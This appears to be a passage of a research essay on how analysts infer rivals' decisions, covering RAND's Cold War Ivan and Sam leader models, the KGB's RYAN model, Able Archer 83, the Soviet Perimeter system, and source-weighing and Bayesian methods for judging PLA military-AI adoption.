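RAND wrote several Ivans and Sams because nobody knew which was right. Programs of this kind usually copied the rules of proven experts, but there were no experts on superpower war because no such war had ever been fought. An analyst began each version with a short character sketch. Ivan K was opportunistic, fairly willing to take risks and contemptuous of the United States, but strongly averse to nuclear war. He might invade Iran if he saw an opening, without intending to start a war in Europe. Sam 5 saw nuclear weapons as a way to show resolve, and would consider his strategy a failure if demonstrative strikes led to general nuclear fighting. Having several Ivans meant that reviewers did not have to agree on one. One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the Americans would meet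 in a crisis, while others found him very realistic.

Modelling leaders as programs gave analysts a way to work on the question Jack Snyder had asked in 1977, whether Soviet leaders would respond to a limited nuclear strike with restraint. Sam 5's strategy depended on the answer. Ivan K, faced with signs that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, would consider pre-empting, responding in kind, or not responding at all if he had nearly won. The programs could not show what a real Soviet leader would do, but to write their rules, analysts had to spell out circumstances that essays on deterrence often left vague. Davis (1989) reported in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* that modelling NATO's strategy rigorously could change people's basic views about escalation.

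Each Ivan also had an image of the United States, which could be wrong. The builders sketched six of these images. Blue 1 was slow and indecisive and might back down, while Blue 6 was willing to strike first at almost any level of conflict. An Ivan might invade Iran assuming he faced Blue 1. If the war then spread to Europe and he saw signs that NATO would use nuclear weapons there, a rule replaced Blue 1 with Blue 3, who would follow NATO's declared plans up to an all-out strike. If he saw signs of something worse, he switched to Blue 6. An American alert might count as such a sign for one Ivan, who saw it as a provocation, but not for another, who saw it as a sensible precaution. An analyst could trace how misjudging the Americans drew Ivan into a larger war than he wanted.

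Nobody could validate these models in the usual sense, because there had been no superpower war to compare them with. Davis and colleagues proposed looser tests: whether the models did as well as experienced human teams, whether they accounted for the variables that people with high-level policy experience thought important, whether reviewers found their style of decision realistic, and whether working with them sharpened analysts' arguments. By April 1986 they believed that the prototypes had passed every test except the comparison with human teams, although RAND had not yet used them in an applied study.

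Those are reasonable tests for a tool that helps people argue, but they would not detect mirror-imaging. The reviewers came from the same American strategic community as the builders, so an Ivan based on an assumption they all shared would have passed. Every version also had some assumptions in common. All the Ivans and Sams went through the same steps and weighed the same status, prospects and risks, differing mainly in the ratings they gave. The builders took it as "an article of faith" that a reasonably stable and rational leadership would behave in consistent patterns, and they left out leaders' personal political troubles. BDM's interviewees later described Brezhnev as having been too ill for years to lead in any consistent pattern. Most of RAND's scenarios also began with a Soviet invasion, whereas Soviet writers had similar wars begin with American aggression.

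The programs did have an advantage over the language models that researchers now use to play leaders, because an analyst who disagreed with one of Ivan's decisions could find the rule that produced it and change it.

### How RYAN measured the danger of an attack

RYAN, or VRYAN, was a Russian abbreviation for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The name referred to both a computer model of the balance of power and an order to Soviet intelligence officers worldwide to look for signs of a coming attack. Much of what is publicly known about the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret review that the US government later declassified in part.

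The KGB developed the model in the 1970s and told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance properly without one. According to the passage quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the database held more than 40,000 weighted elements. These reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

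The program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The Advisory Board gave these values:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The danger level, below which the KGB and the military would warn the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

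The board also recorded a claim that Moscow would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. It found no evidence that the Politburo had planned this or that anyone had tied the model to military operations, and it could not tell how much the monthly results influenced the leaders. A score of 40 is therefore better read as the point at which the KGB would have raised the alarm than as a known launch threshold.

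KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it gained decisive superiority, so their model tracked whether Americans could attack successfully and provided much less information about whether they wanted to. The assumption fits Soviet military thought better than American behaviour. Soviet writers consistently argued that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would have an overwhelming advantage, but the United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union in that time.

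Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspected that a number with a scientific air appealed to them, though it conceded that putting much stock in a computer's verdict on something so complex might seem absurd. An American reasoning from US practice would probably have expected them to treat such a model as one input among many. Davis and colleagues took it for granted that people would override their own programs and sometimes laugh at the results. American intelligence had also run simulations approximating the Soviet model, which suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives, so a pessimistic score was not simply paranoia.

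In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its intelligence officers in NATO countries that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the strike. It thought nuclear consultations among NATO members would probably be one of the stages of immediate preparation for an attack. Officers had to report every two weeks, even when they had nothing new.

Some of the indicators were obvious, such as the readiness of President Reagan's airborne headquarters, the activities of the National Security Council and the plans of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Moscow also wanted to know about movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Officers in London had instructions to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and to report blood drives. A country preparing for war might well collect blood, but countries at peace do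 so all the time, so a reader can infer very little from a report of a blood drive without knowing how common they are.

None of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent in what Moscow asked for, often without context or a named source. In March 1984 the London office cabled Moscow a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a matter "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised a report on a local blood-donor campaign as especially interesting. According to the Advisory Board, anxious leaders demanded more reports, and the reports made them more anxious. American agencies may have added to the anxiety. The FBI told the board that some material they passed to Soviet intelligence through double agents could have suggested plans for a pre-emptive attack.

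A CIA monograph (1997) traces RYAN and Soviet perceptions of the threat partly to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941. According to another CIA account, Soviet leaders wanted warning of an attack more to strike new American missile sites first than to prepare retaliation.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the fictional background, in which a war that began among the superpowers' clients in Yemen spread to Syria and Iran, and Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. That year staff tested new procedures for releasing the weapons, and for the first time messages before the exercise moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. NATO was in effect rehearsing the consultations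 and preparations that the KGB had told its officers to look for.

The Advisory Board concluded that the Soviet response went well beyond the usual monitoring. The KGB told its offices in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. The Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. By 11 November the alert seemed to be over.

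American intelligence did not think Soviet leaders were really afraid. A December 1983 CIA analysis, published by the National Security Archive, described Moscow as "playing up the 'war danger'" and expecting no military confrontation soon. Two estimates in 1984 repeated this judgement with great confidence and dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board disagreed, concluding that some Soviet leaders had feared an attack under cover of the exercise. It said US-Soviet relations might have been on "a hair trigger" in 1983.

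Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) draws on the Eastern bloc's political, military and intelligence archives to argue that RYAN was nowhere near operational at the time of the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The board had read hundreds of documents, but the more than 75 people it interviewed were American and British officials, and it recommended interviewing Soviet and East European officials as well.

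The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An intelligence service can order its officers to collect indicators long before it has a working system for turning them into a warning, and the model's score of 45 dates from 1984. The board also had doubts. It could not judge how deep the fear went, and American intelligence had seen none of the large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations that most analysts expected before an attack on NATO. The Soviet Union took many of its military precautions in secret, which makes them hard to explain as propaganda, but they fit a wish to be able to retaliate at least as well as they fit an imminent strike. The evidence that parts of the Soviet military and intelligence services were truly alarmed is much stronger than the evidence for the popular story that Moscow nearly launched an attack.

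Mirror-imaging affected both sides. Americans knew that they were not planning to start a war and found it hard to believe that anyone in Moscow thought otherwise. Warsaw Pact exercises always had NATO attack under cover of a large training manoeuvre, and Soviet war plans had long used the same ruse for a pre-emptive attack on NATO. Soviet officers who suspected Able Archer expected NATO to do what they might have done themselves.

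The Advisory Board suggested a method that would have helped even if the American estimates had been right. It proposed that analysts list each plausible explanation, here propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or real fear, and weight each one separately for its likelihood and for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought real fear the least likely explanation and still advised caution, because ignoring it would have been the most dangerous mistake. During the exercise, American officers saw signs of the Soviet alert and did not respond, which lowered the risk. The board noted that they relied on instinct, having received no guidance about what the signs might mean.

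### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about losing its leaders in a first strike. The Advisory Board estimated that Soviet leaders would have had at most about ten minutes to decide on a response to a surprise attack, and that probably no more than three people could authorise one. Soviet planners thought the new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach the Moscow area with little or no warning. They believed the missile's range was 2,500 kilometres, but it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow. The leaders were also old and ill, and the top post changed hands three times in three years.

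*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave the public its first detailed account of how Perimeter worked. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former American missile launch officer, reconstructed a test from 13 November 1984. The Soviet General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station near Moscow, which could then operate without further orders. A small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures, but the rest was automatic. Instruments checked for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. When both conditions held, the equipment assembled a launch order and sent it by buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away. In a real war, these rockets would have flown over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting launch orders straight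 to the missiles. In the test, one rocket relayed the order to a single SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

On this account, senior officers chose in a crisis whether to switch the system on. After that, the launch depended on the sensors and the small team at the radio station, and missile crews had no say. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* gives a version in which the rockets authorised surviving crews to launch, so people would still have taken the last step. It also notes widespread disagreement about how autonomous the system was.

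BDM's interviewees also disagreed about the automatic trigger, with its sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and air density. General Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had halted its development because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya report that several others said it was in service but that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. Danilevich was a serious witness, since the National Security Archive's interview record credits him with directing the team that wrote the basic Soviet reference work on nuclear and conventional planning. But as a strategist, he may have known less about the equipment than the missile officers did. Nobody disputes the simpler part of the design, which let a person launch the command rockets by hand.

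Perimeter's purpose is also debatable. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a post on a war-gaming site, quotes two Russians who told Wired magazine that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The logic is sound, and such a system would have eased the pressure to pre-empt or to launch on warning. But this is a flattering explanation offered long afterwards, and Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch rose in a crisis, which is when the system would be on.

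Western analysts learned about Perimeter mainly through interviews. American intelligence had tracked both rockets in 1984, but according to Blair the test had seemed unremarkable. Its meaning became clear after the Soviet collapse, when he interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system and then checked key details with American officials. John Hines, who directed the BDM study, was asking similar questions in Moscow. His *Summary of Interview* records a conversation in December 1992 with a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, and he met a veteran missile engineer the following September. Even then, The Independent reported that other specialists thought Blair's account unlikely, though by no means impossible.

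An American working from US practice would have understood the Soviet fear of such an attack, but would have expected Moscow to respond by giving its commanders launch authority. The United States feared the same kind of attack, and declassified studies had concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill its leaders and cut off their orders. Successive presidents responded by authorising generals and admirals to launch under certain conditions (Blair 2014). The Soviet Union would not accept that kind of delegation. Podvig (2025) describes how, from the early years, units could release weapons only on an order whose codes matched those the General Staff had issued.

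RAND's programmers made a roughly similar guess. In one example of their default settings, once demonstrative nuclear use had begun in Europe, Ivan allowed its global command and its commander on the main European front to use nuclear weapons on a limited scale. The programmers called the example debatable, and it covered a war in progress with a living leader, not a destroyed Moscow.

The Advisory Board avoided that mistake but still did not predict Perimeter. In 1990 it saw no evidence that Soviet leaders had passed launch authority to the General Staff or to the commanders of the nuclear forces, and it inferred that if the leaders failed to act, the country's strategic arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless". That may have been true in 1983, a year before the test that Blair described. But the Board overlooked the possibility that leaders might leave the decision to a machine if they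 would not trust their generals with it.

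## Inferring doctrine from writings, purchases and exercises

Bruce Blair interviewed the builders of Perimeter, but nobody can count on similar access to the builders of China's military AI. Researchers outside government therefore rely mostly on what the PLA and the people around it publish, such as articles, textbooks, purchase notices and pictures of exercises. This material is plentiful, but it is hard to judge how much any of it reveals about what the PLA would do.

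An analyst lists the available sources, ranks them by how tightly each constrains the PLA's behaviour, combines them into a judgement, and then records what is missing. A source constrains behaviour if the PLA would find it difficult or awkward to act differently. An order to every unit constrains the PLA tightly, while an engineer's article about drone swarms constrains it very little, because nobody in the PLA has to act on it.

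| Source, most binding first | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations regulations and joint guidelines | How commanders have orders to fight | Much to outsiders, since the texts are not public |
| Exercises and deployments | What units practise, and with what equipment | Whether it would work in a war, or what state media left out |
| Strategy textbooks | What senior officers agree to teach | Recent decisions |
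| Contract awards | What the PLA has agreed to pay for, and who supplies it | Whether the product arrived, worked or reached a unit |
| Requests for proposals | What some part of the PLA wants | Whether anyone built it |
| Official newspapers | Which ideas the leadership lets officers promote | Whether those ideas are policy |
| Journal articles | Technical problems and debates | What the leadership has decided |

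Regulations are the most binding source, but journals can be more useful because they contain most of the technical detail and outsiders can see almost nothing of the regulations. The best source also depends on the question. A textbook is better evidence than a contract of how the PLA would conduct a campaign, but a contract is better evidence that a headquarters will soon have particular software.

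### Texts that carry authority

In November 2020 China's state news agency announced that the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, had issued guidelines on joint operations, in which several services fight together. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) describes them as the first new joint doctrine in 20 years for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA has not published the text, and Finkelstein doesn't expect it to.

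Finkelstein worked from 37 articles about the guidelines. Most were deliberately superficial about the contents and used nearly identical wording, presumably drafted by the PLA, so they amount to one source rather than 37 independent confirmations. They do establish that the guidelines exist, that they sit at the top of a larger set of regulations, and that the PLA issued them on a trial basis, which suggests it expected to revise them.

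The PLA has no single term for "doctrine" and uses "operations regulations", "operational methods" and "operations laws" instead. Failing to find a Chinese "AI doctrine" is therefore weak evidence that no such guidance exists, because the PLA might have put it under any of those headings.

Textbooks are the next best source after the regulations. Dozens of senior PLA authors work for years on the Academy of Military Science edition of the best-known one, *Science of Military Strategy*, to produce a heavily vetted consensus, according to CIMSEC's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*. The academy is the PLA's main research institute. Consensus takes time to form, and Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* notes that PLA analysts had studied AI and robotics for many years before such teaching materials began to cover them. A 2020 revision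 covered intelligentization more fully than the 2017 text. Textbooks are therefore a good guide to the PLA's settled views but a poor guide to its ongoing debates.

Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, passes on rules for judging how much authority a Chinese military text has. Authoritative books usually have principal editors and an editorial committee rather than individually named authors, and the relevant PLA departments will have coordinated the text. Views on tactics in other publications are mostly just the writer's opinion. Mattis adds that PLA authors often fail to distinguish what the PLA has from what it wants, so a text on how a drone swarm divides up its targets may describe a capability the PLA only plans to have.

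Mattis also warns about deception, which few analysts study. Some Chinese publications exist to rouse the public or deter foreigners. Ranking texts by authority doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a government that wants to deter someone has good reason to do so in its most authoritative texts.

### What officers and engineers write

Researchers at CSET have argued for reading lower-ranking sources, because high-level plans are poor indicators of what a military is doing with AI, and sceptics can dismiss leaders' public statements as talk that commits them to nothing. Engineers who complain about a shortage of sonar data, by contrast, are describing a problem they have run into.

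*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of PLA-linked journals, is the most recent large study of this kind. The team built its list of 16 journals gradually, adding titles in which PLA researchers often published. Most are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*. Where a journal did not put full articles online, the team used abstracts or summaries. They also searched the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and state television by keyword.

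A study of PLA writings found that they were mostly about using AI in kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The PLA writers wanted AI to merge information from different services, coordinate groups of drones and shorten the time between detection and attack. They worried about how little real-world data they had, especially on underwater conditions and air combat, and about commanders who did not understand AI. Some warned of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the intelligence and options that the software has selected.

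Far more of the studies dealt with weapons than with logistics, but there was more evidence of the PLA actually using AI in logistics. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of its use in training. They found only conceptual discussion of faster decisions in combat and machines that cooperate with each other. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since a newspaper can praise a unit's supply management without revealing much. Still, an analyst who measured the PLA's progress by the number of articles on each subject would have ranked these uses in the wrong order.

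For an earlier CSET study, Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates had written 20 of them, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities without PLA ties 12. The writers doubted that the PLA could collect and manage enough military data, build good enough sensors, or test its systems properly.

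Criticising the PLA openly can damage a Chinese author's career, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an author urged China to develop better sensors, Bresnick took this as a sign that the existing ones weren't good enough. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, though engineers in every country also recommend more spending on their own field. Bresnick did not claim that the authors had any influence in the PLA.

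### What silence can show

Wang and colleagues also reported that the PLA authors in their sample had written little about several dangers that the researchers described as routine topics in Western literature, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts outside human control, and escalation. They called these omissions potential blind spots. A military would be more dangerous to face in a crisis if it had never considered how AI might make that crisis worse.

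But the list of dangers came from outside China. The researchers support it by citing a 2025 RAND paper on the security problems of artificial general intelligence, which two of them wrote. Comparing foreign writing with a checklist from the analyst's own country is a good way to notice gaps, but it becomes projection when the analyst assumes that anyone who took a danger seriously would write about it in the same places an American would.

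In the same review, the researchers also found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", even though other parts of the Chinese government were regulating what AI may generate. They explained this gap differently from the first, suggesting that the PLA might take political reliability for granted. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that some authors didn't discuss the risk of escalation because they thought it too obvious, or too sensitive, for a missile journal.

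Wang and colleagues wrote that they could not tell why PLA researchers neglected these subjects. They suggested that the researchers might lack interest, fail to appreciate the risk, be required to keep such matters to classified or internal journals, or leave them to civilians under a division of labour. Some Chinese experts outside the military have discussed these subjects.

Other samples of Chinese military writing look quite different. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 discussed military AI. Their authors warned that unmanned weapons might start a war nobody intended, and that operations might move too fast for political leaders to follow, letting a crisis spiral out of control. Takagi thought these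 warnings resembled those in American articles.

| Study | Sample | What PLA-linked authors wrote about escalation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | 59 journal articles about obstacles to military AI, 2020 to 2022 | Worries that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars |
| Takagi | All *PLA Daily* theory articles from 2023, 132 of them on AI | Warnings about unintended first strikes and escalation |
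| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and press articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | Relatively little |

Even the RAND sample has an exception. Shi Haiming, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and two co-authors warned that AI weapons might start an arms race. They argued that once a "hegemonic country" had deployed autonomous weapons widely, less would deter it from intervening abroad and the threshold for military action would fall. This is an argument about how wars start, but Wang and colleagues discussed it under the heading of adversaries adopting AI. Both descriptions are fair, so a finding of silence can depend heavily on how the researcher classifies each article.

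The choice of journals probably explains much of the disagreement. Someone who looked for essays on nuclear crises in American engineering journals would not find many either. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also searched *PLA Daily*, where Takagi had found such warnings a year earlier. Their keyword searches may have missed articles that Takagi would have caught by examining the whole run. PLA authors may also actually have written less about escalation after 2023, perhaps because they lost interest or because editors discouraged it. Repeating Takagi's full count for 2024 and 2025 would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the claim that PLA engineers rarely discuss escalation in technical journals, not the claim that the PLA is unaware of the risk.

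### Requests and contracts

Purchases are stronger evidence than essays because someone has to pay for them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In a request for proposals, a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The CSET researchers used keywords and a language model to find the relevant notices in a larger collection. They then translated the notices with a language model and read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese.

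PLA buyers wanted software that would monitor news and social media to predict social unrest or political tension. They wanted programs to recognise submarines from sonar data, track satellites, translate Ukrainian documents, and both make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the budgets were fairly small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA was experimenting widely and did not expect every project to succeed. That seems right for the more ambitious requests, since a new command system takes longer than six months to build and test. For simpler products, such as translation software, a short deadline may just mean that the PLA was buying something the supplier already sold. An analyst would have to read the individual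 notice to know which explanation applies.

The collection contains no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons in it. The PLA published the notices largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, so the sample probably overrepresents what such companies make. The researchers could not tell which requests led to a working product, and they did not count requests by purpose because many were too vague or covered several purposes. The notices have since gone offline, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other scholars can contact them with questions but cannot easily check the work on their own.

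Translation is another problem, because the Chinese term for "target detection" can mean either finding something to shoot at or ordinary object detection in an image. The requests about space were shorter than most, and the researchers often could not tell whether an "algorithm" involved AI or only calculated orbits. They included the doubtful cases, which makes sense in a survey of everything the PLA might be interested in, but someone who wants to know how far the PLA has got with AI weapons in space should count only the clear ones.

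Probasco and colleagues organised the requests under C5ISRT, the Pentagon's label for a group of functions that runs from command and communications to surveillance and targeting. Some requests did not fit that label. The PLA also wanted tools to watch individuals, including by recovering deleted data from phones, and to influence what people believe. The researchers added these requests to the study. Keeping strictly to the American label would have left out work that the PLA considers part of its job.

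Contract awards come one step later, when the PLA has picked a supplier. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, in which 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. This is tiny next to China's military budget, which McFaul and colleagues put at several hundred billion dollars a year, although the larger sums are presumably in the secret contracts.

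The awards are most informative about suppliers. State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, and two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010. An analyst who watched only the traditional arms makers would miss a large part of the PLA's AI work. However, the companies reported their own ownership, and some almost certainly have undisclosed ties to the state.

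Trends are harder to establish. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but the researchers were missing a set of contracts from early 2023 and declined to draw firm conclusions. Comparisons with older studies are even less reliable. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and concluded that AI was a small part of what the PLA bought. Dividing 2,857 by 343 would not give a growth rate, because the two studies covered different periods and collected their documents differently.

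Procurement documents record what the PLA sought, but people who cite them often treat them as a record of what it has. A WireScreen study of more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025, reported in The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, found that PLA units and academies had asked for specific chip models 540 times. Nearly half of the requests were for two Nvidia chips, the A100 and A800, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. This is strong evidence that the PLA wanted the chips, but much weaker evidence of how many it received. Reuters reviewed patents, tenders and research papers but could not establish whether companies had built all the products described in them, and cautioned that a patent does not necessarily mean working technology.

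### Exercises, parades and new units

In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would use AI to scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them, but Chinese state media had published pictures of armed robot dogs made by Unitree in military drills.

The pictures show that soldiers have taken robot dogs with weapons attached on an exercise, but not whether the robots were scouting together, as the tender required, or whether a soldier just out of shot was steering each one by remote control. The tender and the pictures are therefore not enough to conclude that the PLA has packs of armed, AI-controlled robot dogs. To find out, an analyst would want video of the robots losing contact with their operators, or an account from the unit of what went wrong, but state media are unlikely to provide either.

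Exercises are among the best evidence of doctrine, because units have limited training time and tend to spend it on things they expect to do. They can also reveal what a military expects from its enemy, as Warsaw Pact exercises did before Able Archer. A single exercise may be an experiment or a demonstration for visiting generals, but if several units repeat the same procedure over a few years, it has probably become part of how the PLA plans to fight.

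Parades are weaker evidence. Before the one in Beijing on 3 September 2025, Chinese media promoted the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. According to Wang and colleagues, a *People's Daily* article gave three examples. Only one, unmanned combat systems, has much to do with fighting. The other two were the use of simulations to rehearse the parade and the use of AI to register and monitor equipment.

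Changes to the PLA's organisation are often better evidence than its writings, because they are expensive and hard to reverse. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and in June 2025 it announced that the force would have its own university, teaching subjects such as big data and intelligent vision. The PLA clearly expects to need many more officers with these skills. Neither change shows how the PLA will use AI in battle, or whether its networks would survive an attack.

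Nobody seems to have systematically compared what PLA authors write with what PLA units later do. Wang and colleagues suggest that future research examine how often concepts from the journals reach deployment, and whether the journals give reliable early warning of what the PLA will field. Without that research, analysts can't say how much a surge of articles about drone swarms should raise their estimate of the chance that the PLA will field them.

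### When the resemblance is real

The PLA sometimes resembles the American military because its officers study the Americans closely and borrow from them. PLA authors writing about AI use the American terms "kill chain" and "OODA loop". The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making. The authors Wang and colleagues reviewed sorted some of their proposals for AI by the step of the loop that the software would support.

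The borrowing extends to doctrine. In Chinese, the 2020 guidelines are called a *gangyao*, an outline of authoritative guidance. Finkelstein notes that PLA writers use the same word for the US Army's 1993 operations manual and the American joint publication on operations. He suspects that the guidelines will play much the same role in the PLA as the main joint publications do in the American armed forces. This inference is much stronger than an assumption that every military must organise its doctrine as the Pentagon does, because it rests on how the PLA itself classifies the American documents.

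A military can change an idea it borrows from a rival. *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare*, a study of how the PLA assesses the military balance, found that PLA thinkers were interested in American net assessment, the broad comparison of two countries' military strengths that Andrew Marshall's office carried out for the Pentagon. The PLA has no obvious equivalent. Its self-assessments are arguably broader, and cover political reliability and mobilisation, which American assessments have hardly ever considered. An American who recognised the PLA's interest in net assessment would therefore be wrong to assume that its officers weighed the same factors.

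Similarly, both militaries are buying decision support systems to speed up decisions, but the PLA also hopes the systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers. Their headquarters might therefore install nearly identical software but rely on it to quite different degrees.

The safest way to argue that a resemblance reflects borrowing is to trace how the idea passed from one military to the other. If a PLA author cites an American manual, a PLA academy teaches it and a PLA unit then practises the procedure, the analyst has evidence of borrowing at each stage and can look for where the PLA changed the idea. Without such evidence, a similarity between two systems may be a coincidence, or the analyst may have imagined it.

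### Combining the evidence

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether PLA units already use the hypothetical target-ranking software from earlier sections. The analyst has found a request for proposals that describes such software and a report of an exercise in which a unit seems to have used it. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two. It starts from a prior, which is the probability the analyst would have given before seeing either item, and adjusts it by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

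likelihood ratio = probability of seeing this evidence if the software is in use ÷ probability of seeing it if the software is not in use

A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference, and the further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence supports the claim. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

The analyst starts with a prior of 0.30. The request for proposals gets a ratio of only 1.2, on the assumption that the PLA would publish such a notice in 60 per cent of cases where it had the software and 50 per cent where it did not. The exercise report gets a ratio of 3, because the analyst would expect to see one in 45 per cent of cases where units had the software, but in only 15 per cent where they did not. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

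1. The prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43.
2. Multiplying by 1.2 for the request gives about 0.51, which is a probability of 0.34.
3. Multiplying by 3 for the exercise gives about 1.54.
4. Converting back, 1.54 ÷ 2.54 is a probability of about 0.61.

The request barely changed the estimate, and even a ratio of 1.2 may be too high. Units often ask for things because they don't have them. If the notice described a first version of the software rather than an upgrade, its ratio could be below 1, making it evidence that the software was not yet in use.

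Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once the analyst has allowed for whether the software is in use. They might not be, because the PLA could have issued the request to get a prototype for that very exercise. In that case, the request adds nothing to the exercise report and the answer is 0.56. The difference is small here because the request was weak evidence. It would be much larger if the analyst had two exercise reports, each with a ratio of 3, that came from the same state television broadcast. Counting them separately would give 0.79 instead of the correct 0.56.

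The result also depends on the prior. With the same evidence, an analyst who started at 0.10 would finish at 0.29, and one who started at 0.50 would finish at 0.78. Ideally, the prior would be the share of similar past PLA projects that reached units, but no public study gives that figure. An American analyst who used the Pentagon's record with prototypes instead would be mirror-imaging, and the precise final figure would make this easy to miss.

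The same method shows why silence in technical journals is very weak evidence that PLA officers are unconcerned about escalation. If these journals would publish little on the subject 95 per cent of the time when officers were unconcerned, and 85 per cent of the time when they were worried, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1. A full year of theory articles in *PLA Daily* without a single warning would be stronger evidence. If unconcerned officers would produce such a year 90 per cent of the time and worried ones 30 per cent, the ratio would be 3.

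Finally, the analyst should write down what is missing. For the target-ranking software, the analyst might report a probability of about 0.6 and add that nobody has seen the relevant regulations, that the request may never have led to a contract, and that the account of the exercise came from state media. The analyst should also say what evidence would change the estimate. A contract to maintain the software would raise it considerably, since units don't usually pay to maintain something they don't have. A second request for a basic version a year later would lower it. None of this evidence would show whether an officer has to approve the software's rankings before anyone fires.

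## Inferring which decisions a rival will leave to machines

Direct evidence of which decisions a rival leaves to machines is rare, so analysts rely on general ideas about which states delegate decisions. It is better to state those ideas openly and test them, because an analyst without an explicit theory will probably assume that the rival delegates as the analyst's own military does.

### Three theories of delegation

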